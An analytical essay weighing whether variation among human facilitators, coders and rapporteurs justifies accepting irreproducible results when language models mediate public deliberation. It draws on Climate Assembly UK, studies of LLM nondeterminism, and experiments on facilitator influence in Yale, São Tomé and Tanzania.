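# Human facilitators as the baseline for judging irreproducible AI-mediated deliberation

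## What facilitators and models do in a deliberation, and the objection at issue

Public deliberation is a way of consulting citizens in which they learn about an issue, discuss it and give reasons for their views before anyone counts votes or writes recommendations. Governments and parliaments often do this through a mini-public, a small body of citizens, usually randomly selected, that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. The larger mini-publics, with around a hundred members, are called citizens' assemblies. In all of them, somebody has to help turn what the participants say into the result that reaches the public. A facilitator (or moderator) runs the discussion, a coder sorts contributions into themes, and a rapporteur (or summary writer) writes the record. "Mediator" is the umbrella term for a person or computer program in any of these roles.

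Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do parts of the facilitator's work. Critics object that the result then depends on which model the organisers happened to use. Defenders answer that it has always depended on which facilitators they hired.

### One assembly, from invitation to report

In 2019 six select committees of the House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK to consider how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. *Evaluation of Climate Assembly UK* (Elstub, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) followed it from start to finish. Parliament posted 30,000 invitations to households, and 1,748 people replied that they were interested and free. A computer picked 110 of them so that the group resembled the population in age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, urban or rural home and concern about climate change, and 108 attended.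 They met over three weekends in a Birmingham hotel and, after the pandemic began, three more online. In Birmingham they sat seven or eight to a table, with one professional facilitator at each.

The facilitator is the first mediator to affect the result. Facilitators follow a plan that the organisers drew up in advance, as DemocracyNext's *During the assembly* explains, but no plan can specify whom to call on next, when to ask for a reason or how to restate a muddled point. In the sample of table discussions that Elstub and his co-authors transcribed, members made 1,036 contributions and facilitators made 596, more than a third of the total. Members questioning experts in front of the whole room could ask a facilitator to put the question for them, and many did. The evaluators saw a risk that the facilitator would get the meaning wrong, but they preferred that risk to leaving the question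 unasked.

They also concluded that the facilitators stayed neutral on climate policy. That is reassuring about bias, but facilitators who are neutral on the issue can still affect the result. A facilitator with no opinion about home heating still decides whether to press a quiet member to go on. The Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland* reports that facilitators asked for reasons more often as the assembly went on, and members gave reasons more often, although the later tasks called for reasons anyway, which may explain part of the rise.

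Theme coding comes next. It means sorting each contribution under one or more themes, so that someone can count and rank them. On the first Sunday, members at each table proposed principles that should guide the path to net zero. The facilitators collected and sorted the suggestions, and the members then voted on 25 principles. Members could not vote separately for a suggestion that the facilitators had merged into a broader principle. The facilitators did similar work between the second and third weekends, when they turned members' lists of important points into material for the next meeting. They did it again overnight during the third weekend, so that each topic group could read on Saturday morning what the other groups had written on Friday evening.

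Someone also has to write the report. The sample budget in the *How to guides* from Involve, the charity that ran the climate assembly, allows £3,000 to £6,000 for reporting and contact with participants, and £20,000 to £30,000 for facilitating the meetings. The climate assembly's vote totals would have been the same whoever wrote its report, but the prose around them depended on the writer. The organisers had collected members' comments on each policy option so that the report could offer more than numbers, and a writer had to select and condense them. Members saw early drafts on the Saturday of the last weekend and kept commenting on later ones. The final report came out in September 2020.

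Four "expert leads" also shaped the outcome by suggesting speakers and drafting many of the options on which members voted. They drew partly on members' comments from earlier weekends when drafting, and to that extent they were mediators too. Their suggestions of speakers affected what members heard, not what happened to members' own words, and replacing a facilitator or rapporteur with a language model would not change that influence.

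### What a language model does in each role

In running a discussion, a model can check posts for civility, recommend comments to read and help to even out participation, though practice is more cautious. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a live platform whose operators use AI to flag contributions that look toxic and leave human supervisors to decide what to do about them. For theme coding, a model drafts a list of themes from the written responses and then matches each response to the themes that fit. *Consult*, a May 2025 record from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a government tool with this design, then at the pre-deployment stage. For group statements, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's experimental Habermas Machine, which generates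 many candidate statements from participants' written opinions, predicts how each participant would rank them and returns the predicted winner for criticism.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that models can replace the teams of trained facilitators who would otherwise read, categorise and distil thousands of contributions, and that none of this requires AI to render judgments on participants' behalf. It is hard to believe that the work takes no judgement, because whoever reduces the suggestions of fifteen tables to 25 principles has to decide which suggestions amount to the same thing. If a program does this work, its output determines which suggestions are treated as the same.

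### The charge

Suppose a council runs 4,000 comments on a housing plan through a model, publishes the ten leading themes and cites them in its decision. A resident wants to know what the list would have looked like if the council had used another company's model, or the same company's model after an update. Processing the same comments again with a different model or version is called a rerun. If reruns give different lists, the result shows model dependence, meaning it changes with the provider, model or version even though nobody has changed their mind about housing. The objection to what the council did is then as follows.

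1. A language model stood between what participants contributed and the published result.
2. With another model, version or provider, the same contributions could have led to a result that differs in ways that matter.
3. Nothing that participants said explains the difference.
4. The more a result turns on something of that kind, the less reason people have to accept it as theirs.

So model dependence weakens the legitimacy of the result.

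Tessler and his co-authors, who use the Habermas Machine as their main example and see a good deal of promise in it, agree that the opacity and unpredictability of language models can undermine the legitimacy of what the models produce. In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, Sharoff (2026) suggests why the differences might affect some people more than others. Developers typically train models to summarise using formal text such as news articles and government reports, so a model summarising public comments may favour residents who write that way and omit or misrepresent what others say. Sharoff presents this as a plausible scenario, and did not measure it or test whether some models do it more than others. If some do, the choice of model partly determines whose comments are represented in the summary.

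Legitimacy here means that the people bound by a result have good reason to accept it as theirs. The assembly's recommendations were not themselves binding, because they went to committees that were free to set them aside. But they may lead to laws, which bind everyone, including the millions who did not take part and cannot check the report against their own memory of the discussion.

Whether people accept a result is a separate question. Participants may be content with a summary that omits the views of a third of them, because nobody has shown them what is missing. They may also reject a faithful summary merely because a computer produced it, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Tessler and colleagues write that this distrust can also undermine legitimacy, but on the definition above it does so only when the distrust has some basis. They also cite a finding that participants on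 Stanford's online platform rated discussions under an automated moderator as highly as those under human moderators. This finding, like surveys of the wider public, is good evidence about acceptance, but it does not show whether the participants had good reason to be satisfied.

### The reply

Defenders of AI mediation can accept nearly everything in the charge and still resist its conclusion by replying that "people do it too." Stated in full, this argument needs five premises.

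1. People did this work before models did, and they brought their own leanings and habits to it.
2. With another facilitator, coder or rapporteur, the same contributions could have led to a result that differs in ways that matter.
3. The differences between one person and another are at least as large as the differences between one model and another.
4. The public has good reason to accept results that passed through people.
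5. Apart from the size of these differences, nothing about a model's influence makes it worse than a person's.

So the public has good reason to accept results that passed through a model, and model dependence does not defeat their legitimacy.

Few people will dispute that human mediators have leanings. Sharoff goes further and argues that institutions exclude people through their ordinary habits of language, even when no computer is involved, because those who do not command the official register struggle to follow the discussion and others may disregard what they say. It is also easy to believe that another facilitator would have sorted the Birmingham suggestions differently, but how differently has to be measured, and supporting the third premise requires measuring both people and models.

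The fifth premise is easy to leave unstated and may be the weakest. A facilitator's quirks affect one table at one assembly, but if a hundred councils buy the same model, its quirks could affect all hundred results. Members can also ask a facilitator why she merged two suggestions and hold her to the answer, and it is not obvious what the equivalent would be for a model. Either point could defeat the reply even if people vary far more than models do.

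Unlike the others, the fourth premise is a judgement about which results deserve acceptance, so no measurement of variation can establish it. What the reply proves depends on how firmly one holds this premise.

### Three conclusions that the reply might support

Someone who points out that people are inconsistent too may want to show that model dependence is no problem at all. That argument requires the strongest form of the fourth premise, that results mediated by people were fine as they stood, even though they depended on the mediator. An organiser who switches to a model would then have nothing further to do.

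A more modest conclusion is that dependence on the model is as large a problem as dependence on human mediators. This does not establish whether a problem of that size is tolerable. An organiser who accepts the conclusion should apply to the model whatever checks she used with human mediators.

One could also conclude that dependence on particular facilitators and the irreproducibility of models are both problems, and that the first was neglected. The defender's evidence that the options on a ballot depended on which facilitators did the sorting may lead a reader to doubt the older practice rather than worry less about the new one. That conclusion means giving up the fourth premise in the list above. An organiser who accepts this view owes participants better checks on both facilitators and models.

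One can hold that the two problems are equally large and that both were neglected. But it is hard to use evidence of human inconsistency to show that there is no problem. Each new finding that rapporteurs disagree makes models look better by comparison, but it also weakens the claim that the public had good reason to accept what the rapporteurs wrote.

### Why a comparison is not yet an excuse

"People do it too" is sound as a comparison. It sets the standard for judging the model at a human baseline, meaning the variation and bias that appear when people do the same task. In the example, the council's alternative to the model was a team of officials or contractors working through 4,000 comments against a deadline, not a flawless reader. If both options have a defect to the same degree, the defect is no reason to choose one over the other. A critic who writes as though the human coder had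 no influence on the list is mistaken.

Comparing a model with human facilitators only makes sense if humans can do the same task. *Habermolt* (2026) says that AI mediators can draw together hundreds or thousands of opinions, a scale no human facilitator could match, and Tessler and his colleagues likewise think that a human mediator could not do this for even twenty people. This is persuasive when a single statement has to reflect everyone's opinion. It is less persuasive for theme coding, because teams of civil servants do read and count the responses to large consultations by hand, although DSIT notes that this often takes them many months. Where no human version of the task exists, the claim that "people do it too" is false, and the alternative to the model is a smaller deliberation or a plain vote.

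The phrase is much weaker as an excuse. Suppose a resident's worry about flooding is missing from the council's ten themes. Telling her that a human coder would probably have lost it too gives her no reason to accept the list as hers. Similarly, an examiner who marks a script unfairly is still at fault even if a colleague would have marked it just as badly. The comparison may clear the council of blame if it had no better method at a bearable cost, but the result may still not deserve acceptance.

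A defender who argues from the comparison to legitimacy has to say why the human-mediated result deserved acceptance, and then show that the same reason holds when a model does the facilitator's job. In the climate assembly, much of that reason did not depend on the facilitators. Members heard one another directly, cast most of their votes by secret ballot and commented on drafts of the report. If a council collects comments online, has a model sort them and publishes the list without first showing it to the people who wrote in, it cannot give any of those reasons, however well the model compares with a human coder.

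## Deciding what ought to come out the same on a second run

A critic who calls an AI-mediated result irreproducible could mean that the same model gives a different list of themes on a second attempt, that another company's model gives a different list, or that another group of residents would have written different comments. Replying that human facilitation has the same problem answers some of these complaints better than others. The differences also vary in importance, from a changed adjective, which is rarely worth investigating, to a reversed recommendation, which nearly always is.

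### Three repetitions and four outputs

The council in the housing example could give the same 4,000 comments to the same mediator again (the same model version or the same official) or to a different mediator. Both are reruns, because the participants' input stays fixed. Holding the whole consultation again with new participants would be a replication.

Only coders and rapporteurs can do a rerun. A facilitator's questions change what people say next, and a second facilitator cannot lead the same group through a conversation they have already had. An organiser can feed a transcript to a model and see what question it would have generated at minute twenty, but not how the group would have answered. Facilitation can only be repeated through replication, with different participants as well as a different facilitator.

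Whether a difference should trouble anyone depends on the kind of repetition and on the output:

| Output | Same mediator, same input | Another mediator, same input | New participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | No, if the meaning stays the same | No, unless people will vote on the exact words | No |
| List of themes | Yes, if a concern disappears | Yes, if a concern disappears; no, if it only moves under a fair new heading | Only if a widely held concern disappears |
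| Ranking of themes | Yes, unless the themes are nearly tied | Yes, if the order decides what gets attention | Only if the gap was large |
| Recommendation | Yes | Yes | It depends on what the organisers claimed for it |

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, distinguishes differences in text from differences in consequences. Two runs of a customer-support program may phrase a reply differently, which is usually harmless, or they may act differently, with one asking a question and the other sending the case to a human. The same distinction applies to themes. If one run labels a theme "drainage" and another labels it "surface water", a resident worried about flooding loses nothing. But if the second run folds drainage into "infrastructure", her concern may disappear from the published list while infrastructure rises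 to the top.

Rankings are fragile because the counts for different themes are often close. If 412 comments mention parking and 409 mention schools, a coder who reads four comments differently can swap them. The swap shows that the order meant little and that the council should have reported a tie. A recommendation that reverses on the same input is worse. Either the participants' contributions did not support it, or they were evenly split and the report left that out.

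Critics can easily ask too much of replication. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, report a median of 40 participants in the OECD's database of mini-publics. They calculate that if 60% of a population favours a policy, random samples of 40 will usually show support somewhere between 45% and 75%, even before any discussion. A sample this small may be enough for a majority vote on a lopsided question, but they warn that small errors can have large political consequences when the output is a list of the top three issues.

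Discussion then adds group effects, since one persuasive member may sway everyone else in the room. Spada and Peixoto had argued earlier, in *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens’ assemblies and similar innovations*, that similar groups going through an identical process should produce similar output. In their 2025 paper, they argue that only an average over several independent mini-publics could come close to what the whole population would decide after deliberating, and they knew of no design that had combined mini-publics in this way. New participants might therefore recommend something else even with a professional facilitator at every table, so this is not a special fault of AI-mediated assemblies. If the organisers claim that their assembly decided what the public would have decided, a second assembly that disagrees is evidence against that claim, whether the mediator was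 a human or an AI.

### What changes between one run and the next

Most sources of variation in people have a rough counterpart in models.

| What can change | Human coder or rapporteur | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Another person | Another provider or model |
| Instructions | Training and briefing | Wording of the prompt |
| The occasion | Mood, fatigue, time pressure | Random sampling, numerical rounding |
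| Order of the material | What the person read just before | Which comments share a prompt, and in what order |
| Change over time | Experience and forgetting | Silent updates by the provider |
| Availability | The person leaves, or remembers the first attempt | The provider retires the version |

The causes of variation in the human column are familiar. An official who has just read forty comments about parking may count a complaint about a narrow road as another parking comment, but might not have done so on another morning. The causes on the model's side are less familiar.

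A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one using pseudo-random numbers. Each token becomes part of the input for the next step, so a single different draw can change the rest of the text. In principle, the operator can control this randomness. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the model produces the same text every time if the operator fixes its weights (the numbers that training produced), the input, the decoding settings, the state of the pseudo-random generator and the numerical environment.

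A setting called temperature governs how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which should remove chance, but hosted models still vary in practice. In September 2025 Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced this mainly to the way servers process many customers' requests together in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a different sum. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A council's list of themes can therefore depend, very slightly, on how many other people were using the service at the time.

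The company asked a model whose weights anyone can download to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City. Both are correct, so this first difference was only in wording. When the company replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that ignore batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for the same load in a test on a smaller model.

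*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding barely changes token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. For theme coding, this suggests that clear comments will keep their labels, while comments that fit either of two themes may switch. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) points out another drawback of setting the temperature to zero. The software picks the most probable token even when the runner-up was almost as probable, so a council may get the same list every time and never learn how close the alternatives were.

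Prompt wording matters on some tasks and hardly at all on others. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found substantial disagreement between labels produced by prompts with the same meaning. In Messing's analysis of three models rating the safety of 141 chatbot answers, prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score, while the choice of model accounted for 43.8%. Repeat runs also accounted for less than 0.5% of that variance, although scores for individual answers varied a good deal between runs. The equivalent in a consultation would be a steady count of comments about flooding, even though some of the comments included in it changed from run to run. Those changes matter more to a resident who looks up how the council classified her comment than to someone who only needs the count.

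The last two rows of the table concern control more than chance. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can withdraw it, or change it without telling customers. A fixed seed (the starting number for the pseudo-random draws) does not help after that, because the council is no longer asking the same model. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) adds that hardware also affects results and that users often cannot control which hardware they get.

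A council that stores an open-weight model can rerun it years later. To get exactly the same text, it has to keep the weights, the software, the prompt, the comments in their original order, the settings and the seed, and it needs compatible hardware. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes a deterministic mode that supports this in SGLang, a free and widely available program for running models. Nobody outside the provider can rerun a hosted model once it is retired. A human rapporteur can't repeat her first run either, because she remembers her report and has changed since writing it.

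A defender of AI mediation can therefore claim an advantage over human facilitators on exact reruns, provided that the organisers chose and stored the right kind of model. The advantage is real but narrow. An exact rerun lets an outsider confirm that this model produced the published list from these comments and that nobody edited it afterwards, but it doesn't show whether another model would have produced a similar list.

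### How much of the variation belongs to the mediator

Suppose, as an invented example, that the council publishes the percentage of comments that mention flooding. Imagine that it could run the whole exercise hundreds of times, each time with new residents, a new mediator and a new occasion. The percentages would scatter around an average. Variance, the average squared distance from that average, measures the scatter, and if the three sources act independently their variances add up:

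total variance = participants + mediator + occasion

25 = 12 + 9 + 4

The mediator accounts for 9 of the 25, or 36% of the variance. Taking square roots gives the standard deviations in percentage points, which are 5 for the total and 3 for the mediator alone.

Each kind of repetition includes a different part of this sum. When the council compares two runs, whatever stayed fixed cancels out and whatever changed counts twice, once for each run. The difference between two runs by the same mediator has a variance of 2 × 4 = 8, or a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. For two runs by different mediators on the same comments, the variance is 2 × 13 = 26, or about 5.1 points. For a full replication with a new mediator, it is 2 × 25 = 50, or about 7.1 points. If the flooding figure jumps by seven points between two consultations, a critic who blames the change of model is attributing to it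 differences that may have come from the residents.

Separating the 9 from the 4 requires each mediator to do the job at least twice. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tested models on reworded questions, ran each version only once. It therefore treats its estimate of the effect of rewording as an upper bound, since the estimate may include run-to-run variation. A council that tries five models once each can likewise easily attribute a difference to the choice of provider when it was partly due to chance.

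The 36% also depends on how many people took part. If four times as many residents respond, and they respond independently, the participants' variance falls from 12 to 3. The total falls to 16 and the mediator's share rises to 56%, although the mediator still shifts the figure by the same 3 points. It is therefore safer to report the points along with the share. In Messing's simulations, conventional margins of error, which count only the number of items, miss the true value more often as the items increase, because the variance from prompts and models does not shrink with them. A consultation with 40,000 comments can yield a figure that looks precise to a fraction of a point, even though using another model would change it by several points.

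Messing also declines to treat the model as a random draw, because people usually choose it on purpose, and recommends publishing how the result changes with that choice. This seems right for a council too. The council chose its supplier deliberately, and a resident wants to know about the models the council could have bought rather than a hypothetical population of models.

### Noise, and the bias that reruns cannot find

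In their book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation of this sort noise, and they divide it further. Level noise is a consistent difference between judges, a term that covers anyone who makes an assessment. Pattern noise arises when judges respond differently to particular cases. Occasion noise comes from passing influences such as fatigue. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to cancer radiotherapy, gives the formula as system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² and counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise. In the flooding example, system noise² is 13. Level noise and the lasting part of pattern noise make up the mediator's 9, and occasion noise is the remaining 4.

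In theme coding, a coder who applies every theme generously adds level noise. All the counts rise by roughly the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same, and the noise matters only to someone who quotes the counts. A coder who overlooks flooding when residents write about "the drains backing up" adds pattern noise, which lowers the count for that theme alone and can reorder the list. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reports a small example of such reordering in human ratings. Three people rated emojis that language models had chosen for sentences, and leaving out either of two of the raters changed which model came first.

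Bias is a different kind of error, the average distance from the right answer. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates it with a team at a shooting range whose shots all land close together but away from the bull's-eye, so anyone could predict where the next shot will go. Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared.

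Suppose that 20% of the comments mention flooding, by a count that the residents accept. Human coders who are right on average, with the system noise² of 13 given above, have a mean squared error of 13. A model that returns 12% on every run has no noise, but its bias of 8 points gives it a mean squared error of 64, about five times that of the human coders.

Reruns would never reveal bias, because finding it requires something to compare the output with. Kahneman recommends that organisations hold a "noise audit", in which several employees judge the same cases separately. One attraction of the audit is that nobody needs to know the correct answer, because the spread of the judgments is enough to measure noise. Messing draws the same line between reliability, which splitting the variance can measure, and validity, which requires outside evidence of the right answer.

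Sunstein (2022) argued in *Governing by Algorithm?* that algorithms eliminate noise, so public bodies that use them treat like cases alike more often. He also acknowledged that algorithms can encode discrimination. Language models that sample their output do not eliminate noise, though a stored model with fixed settings comes close. Both can encode discrimination. If a model regularly overlooks informal writing, as Sharoff suspects some do, fixing the seed makes it overlook the same residents every time.

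The same error can be noise to one observer and bias to another. If one of ten models consistently gives figures three points too high, someone comparing all ten sees its error as part of the scatter. A council that uses only that model sees no scatter, and every figure it publishes is three points too high.

### Whether a legitimate result has to be repeatable

Some sound procedures are unrepeatable by design. A second draw for Climate Assembly UK would have picked different people, and that doesn't count against the first. Spada and Peixoto doubt that small mini-publics can claim to represent the population, but they still defend choosing members by lot because it makes them hard for an organised minority to take over. They contrast this with an online town hall under President Obama, in which over 92,000 people submitted questions and participants cast about 3.6 million votes on them.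 Seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget concerned legalising marijuana, after a campaign by a group that advocates it. Anyone could have recounted the votes and got the same ten questions, but those questions were a poor guide to what Americans wanted to ask about the budget in a recession.

A defender can argue that if a lottery may decide who speaks, chance might also decide which of several competent rapporteurs, or which run of a model, produces the report. Variation between reports would then be no more objectionable than the lottery.

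The comparison with a lottery holds only in part. A fair lottery gives each person the same chance, and the organisers announce it beforehand and cannot steer it. Choosing a rapporteur at random gives each rapporteur the same chance, but it does not do this for residents, because someone who writes in fragments may fare badly with nearly all of the candidates. Most councils also buy their model rather than choose it by lot.

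More fundamentally, a report makes claims about what participants think, whereas a lottery only selects, so two draws can differ without contradicting each other. If one run of a report puts flooding first and another puts it sixth, at least one of them is wrong about the comments, and drawing lots between them cannot make the chosen one true. Kahneman makes a similar distinction in the interview with Nesterak. He welcomes variety among film reviewers and confines noise mainly to organisations that make judgements and want to speak with one voice. A council claims to speak with one voice when it publishes "what residents told us", so his definition covers its reports.

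The defender still has a good answer, which is that 4,000 comments may have no single correct summary. One rapporteur groups them by neighbourhood and another by policy area, and residents might recognise themselves in both. Demanding the same list every time would then reward whichever mediator had the most rigid habits. This is a strong point about wording and grouping, and it is why the table above lets those vary. It is much weaker for a ranking or a recommendation, where two outputs can contradict each other outright. It also assumes that readers know the list was one of several fair ones, when the council has published only one. (An organiser who ran the model several times could also have picked the list that suited her.)

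On balance, legitimacy requires a statement about participants to hold up when someone else processes the same input, though not everything has to repeat. The more a report asserts, the harder this requirement is to meet. "Flooding was residents' top concern" fails if a second competent mediator puts schools first. "Flooding and schools were among the most common concerns" would still hold, and for many decisions that is all a council needs.

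## Estimating how much the result depends on the human in the role

The defender's reply assumes that a result depends on the person in the role at least as much as it would depend on the model. A council can measure how much a result depends on the coder by having two people sort the same comments and comparing their lists. Nobody can rerun a conversation, so researchers randomly assign facilitators to groups and check whether the groups' results vary with the facilitator. Their estimates of the facilitator's influence range from over a third of the variation in results to no detectable effect. Much of this difference probably comes from what the organisers asked the facilitators to do.

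### When the facilitator takes sides

In the autumn of 2007, 107 students on a politics course at Yale voted on their own course requirements, without knowing that they were taking part in an experiment. The majority's choice bound the whole class. In the experiment, reported in *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2013), Spada and Vreeland randomly divided the students into 24 groups of four to six within their usual class times and gave each group a graduate student as facilitator. The groups spent 15 minutes discussing whether to write three short papers or one short and one long, and then voted by secret ballot. They did the same for the exam format.

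In each discussion, the facilitator was randomly assigned to stay neutral or to argue for one of the options. Facilitators assigned to argue read out three prepared statements, at the start, halfway through and at the end. Otherwise, they could only nod when a student agreed with them and shake their heads when a student did not.

With neutral facilitators, 17% of the students voted for the long paper. That share was 20.5 percentage points higher when the facilitator argued for the long paper and 14 points lower when the facilitator argued for three short papers. In the exam vote, nearly 94% of students with neutral facilitators chose a midterm and a shorter final over one exam covering the whole course. Arguing for the single exam cut that share by about 20 points. Arguing for the popular format could add little, because almost everyone already supported it.

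These estimates are rough. The 20.5-point effect has a standard error of about 8 points, so the 95% range runs from roughly 4 to 37. The true range is probably wider, because Spada and Vreeland treated the 107 votes as separate observations. They did so because the groups were formed at random, but everyone in a group heard the same script and the same classmates, so the votes contained less information than 107 independent votes would. One of their statistical models puts the effect at 57 points, but it adjusts for many other factors with only 107 students, so the simple comparison is safer.

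An effect of 20 points would overturn a 60–40 majority, but it would not have changed the outcome at Yale, where the long paper would still have had less than 40% of the vote.

The Yale experiment is good evidence that participants respond to the person running the discussion, even one who reads out only three short statements. It is much weaker evidence about the professional facilitators at Climate Assembly UK, who were not trying to persuade anyone. The experiment compared advocates with neutral facilitators, while the defender's claim is about differences between neutral facilitators.

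The experiment also does not show the most that a facilitator could do. The facilitators who argued for an option said afterwards that the script had paralysed them. One of the two researchers spent several months at meetings of the participatory budgeting council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where he saw facilitators interrupt, shout, manipulate the agenda and warn critics of the city government that their projects would get no money. Spada and Vreeland therefore suspect that their figures are too low for places where facilitators have a stake in the outcome.

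The statements also gave an argument along with an endorsement. Facilitators who favoured the long paper pointed out that students could use the short paper as a draft of the long one. A student who changed her vote for that reason may have deliberated well, and a classmate could have made the same point. Another student may have followed the person in charge. Only the second case looks like undue influence, but the experiment cannot distinguish it from the first.

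### Neutral choices can move votes too

A less prominent result from Yale is more informative about ordinary facilitators. Spada and Vreeland also randomly assigned a speaking rule. Some groups let anyone talk at any time, while in others the facilitator gave everyone a chance to speak before anyone could speak twice, and cut off long turns. In the first discussion, the strict rule raised the vote for the long paper, the less popular option, by 17 points, nearly as much as open advocacy did. In the exam vote, it again seemed to help the less popular side, by about 8 points, but that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

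The rule that everyone speaks seems to have affected the vote, though nobody would call a facilitator biased for using it. It may well have improved the discussion by giving students in the minority a hearing they would not otherwise have had. A facilitator who runs a looser discussion makes an equally innocent choice and gets a different result. A critic who looks only for facilitators with opinions about housing or climate policy will miss this kind of influence.

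Scripting facilitators may reduce this dependence. In the experiment, each facilitator led only a few of the 24 groups, and Spada and Vreeland checked whether results differed between facilitators apart from the effect of the script. They found no differences and thought the scripts were the likely reason, though with so few groups per facilitator the check could have missed a moderate difference. The finding still fits the common-sense view that people vary less when they have less to decide. But a scripted facilitator can't respond to what someone has just said, which is a large part of what organisers pay facilitators for.

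The earlier experiments that Spada and Vreeland review do not settle how much facilitation style matters. Fulwider found that people were more likely to change their opinions in groups with a facilitator than in groups without one. Farrar and colleagues compared passive with active facilitators, none of whom expressed views, and found no robust difference in participants' final opinions.

### Why parallel mini-publics are hard to compare

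One way to study facilitation is to hold several deliberations on the same question and run each differently. In Magdeburg, Germany, researchers and the city administration did this with 17 residents in three groups. Each group received the same briefing and materials and had up to three hours to recommend ways to make the city centre better for pedestrians.

Five residents organised themselves. Another seven worked with a professional facilitator who moved them between individual tasks, small groups and plenary discussion, and had them phone acquaintances who might hold different views. The remaining five took part in "dynamic facilitation", in which participants sit facing the facilitator and speak to her one at a time while she writes their points on flip charts.

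In the self-organised group, one man proposed how to proceed and took 31% of the speaking time. The group stopped after an hour and three quarters because its members were unsure whether they had to stay. They rated their satisfaction with the outcome at 3.8 on average, against 4.8 and 4.9 in the groups with facilitators. Members of the dynamic facilitation group rated the variety of perspectives they had heard at 4.2, against 1.8 and 1.3 in the other groups, but they were the least inclined to work with others on the city's future afterwards. Despite the different methods, speaking time was unevenly distributed in much the same way in all three groups, and in each the two people who spoke least were women.

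Facilitation may account for the differences in the scores, but each method had only one group, and each group had different members. If the five people in the dynamic facilitation group happened to hold more varied opinions, they would have reported more varied perspectives under any method. The two facilitators also differed as people, apart from their methods. And since the scores concern the discussion rather than the resulting advice, they do not show whether Magdeburg would have received different recommendations.

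Citizens' juries that meet in parallel in different towns have the same weakness, even when they are larger. If 60% of the public supports a proposal, two randomly selected groups of five will typically differ by about 31 points in their initial support, and two juries of 20 by about 15 points, before any facilitator has spoken. If one jury then approves a wind farm and the other rejects it, the cause could be the facilitators, the jurors, the local landscape or whoever spoke most persuasively. To isolate the facilitator's effect, the organisers have to assign participants and facilitators at random, and some facilitators have to lead more than one group.

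### Leaders who steer and facilitators who hold back

A national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe came close to this design. In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) studied its meetings, which the UN Development Programme had organised to discuss the country's economic priorities, including how to use its oil revenue. According to Spada and Vreeland, the organisers picked discussion leaders at random from a pool of civil society figures and public officials, and some led more than one group.

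If two groups with the same leader give more similar answers than two groups with different leaders, the extra similarity is evidence of the leader's influence. Differences between leaders explained more than a third of the variation in results, and the groups' answers tended towards their leaders' own preferences.

An organiser who copies this calculation has to allow for chance. Suppose 18 leaders run 50 groups between them and have no influence on the results. Each leader has only two or three groups, which will sometimes resemble each other by luck, so an uncorrected calculation would still attribute about a third of the variation to the leaders on average.

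Humphreys and his co-authors recorded the leaders' preferences a week after the meetings, so the groups might have shaped the leaders' views rather than the reverse. They considered this unlikely, since the leaders would have to be both very persuasive and very easily persuaded. If it did happen, the estimate of how much individual leaders influenced their groups would still hold, but the claim that they pulled groups towards their own views might not.

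Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues (2025) observed a similar influence in Myanmar. They randomly assigned union leaders to workers' discussions of the minimum wage, and the leaders built agreement around the union's preferred policy. These leaders had a cause and a following, so they are closer to the advocates at Yale than to a hired facilitator.

A later experiment in Tanzania reached nearly the opposite conclusion on a similar topic, the use of revenue from newly discovered natural gas. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) brought 370 randomly selected people to Dar es Salaam for two days. They used Deliberative Polling, in which participants read or watch balanced briefings, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts and fill in confidential questionnaires before and after. They randomly assigned the participants to 25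 groups of about 15 and randomly assigned facilitators to the groups.

Participants' support for selling the gas abroad rose by nearly 0.3 standard deviations, and their support for paying the revenue directly to households fell by about the same amount. These changes were unrelated to the facilitators' own opinions, and participants did not move towards the initial majority view in their group.

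Sandefur and his co-authors designed the event to limit the facilitators' influence. They told facilitators to encourage people to speak but otherwise remain mostly passive and express no opinion, and they did not ask the groups to vote or agree. Participants in Tanzania answered privately, while those in São Tomé answered as groups, which gives a leader more opportunities to shape the results. The contrast suggests that instructions and voting methods can greatly reduce a facilitator's influence, but it does not prove this because the countries, participants and facilitators also differed.

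The Tanzanian test also looked only for movement towards the facilitator's own opinions. A facilitator who favours exporting gas but spends most of the session on corruption could raise support for independent oversight, and the test would not detect her influence. Because the organisers reshuffled the groups halfway through, many participants will have had two facilitators, which makes the influence of either one harder to find. The safest reading is that passive facilitators did not noticeably impose their own views.

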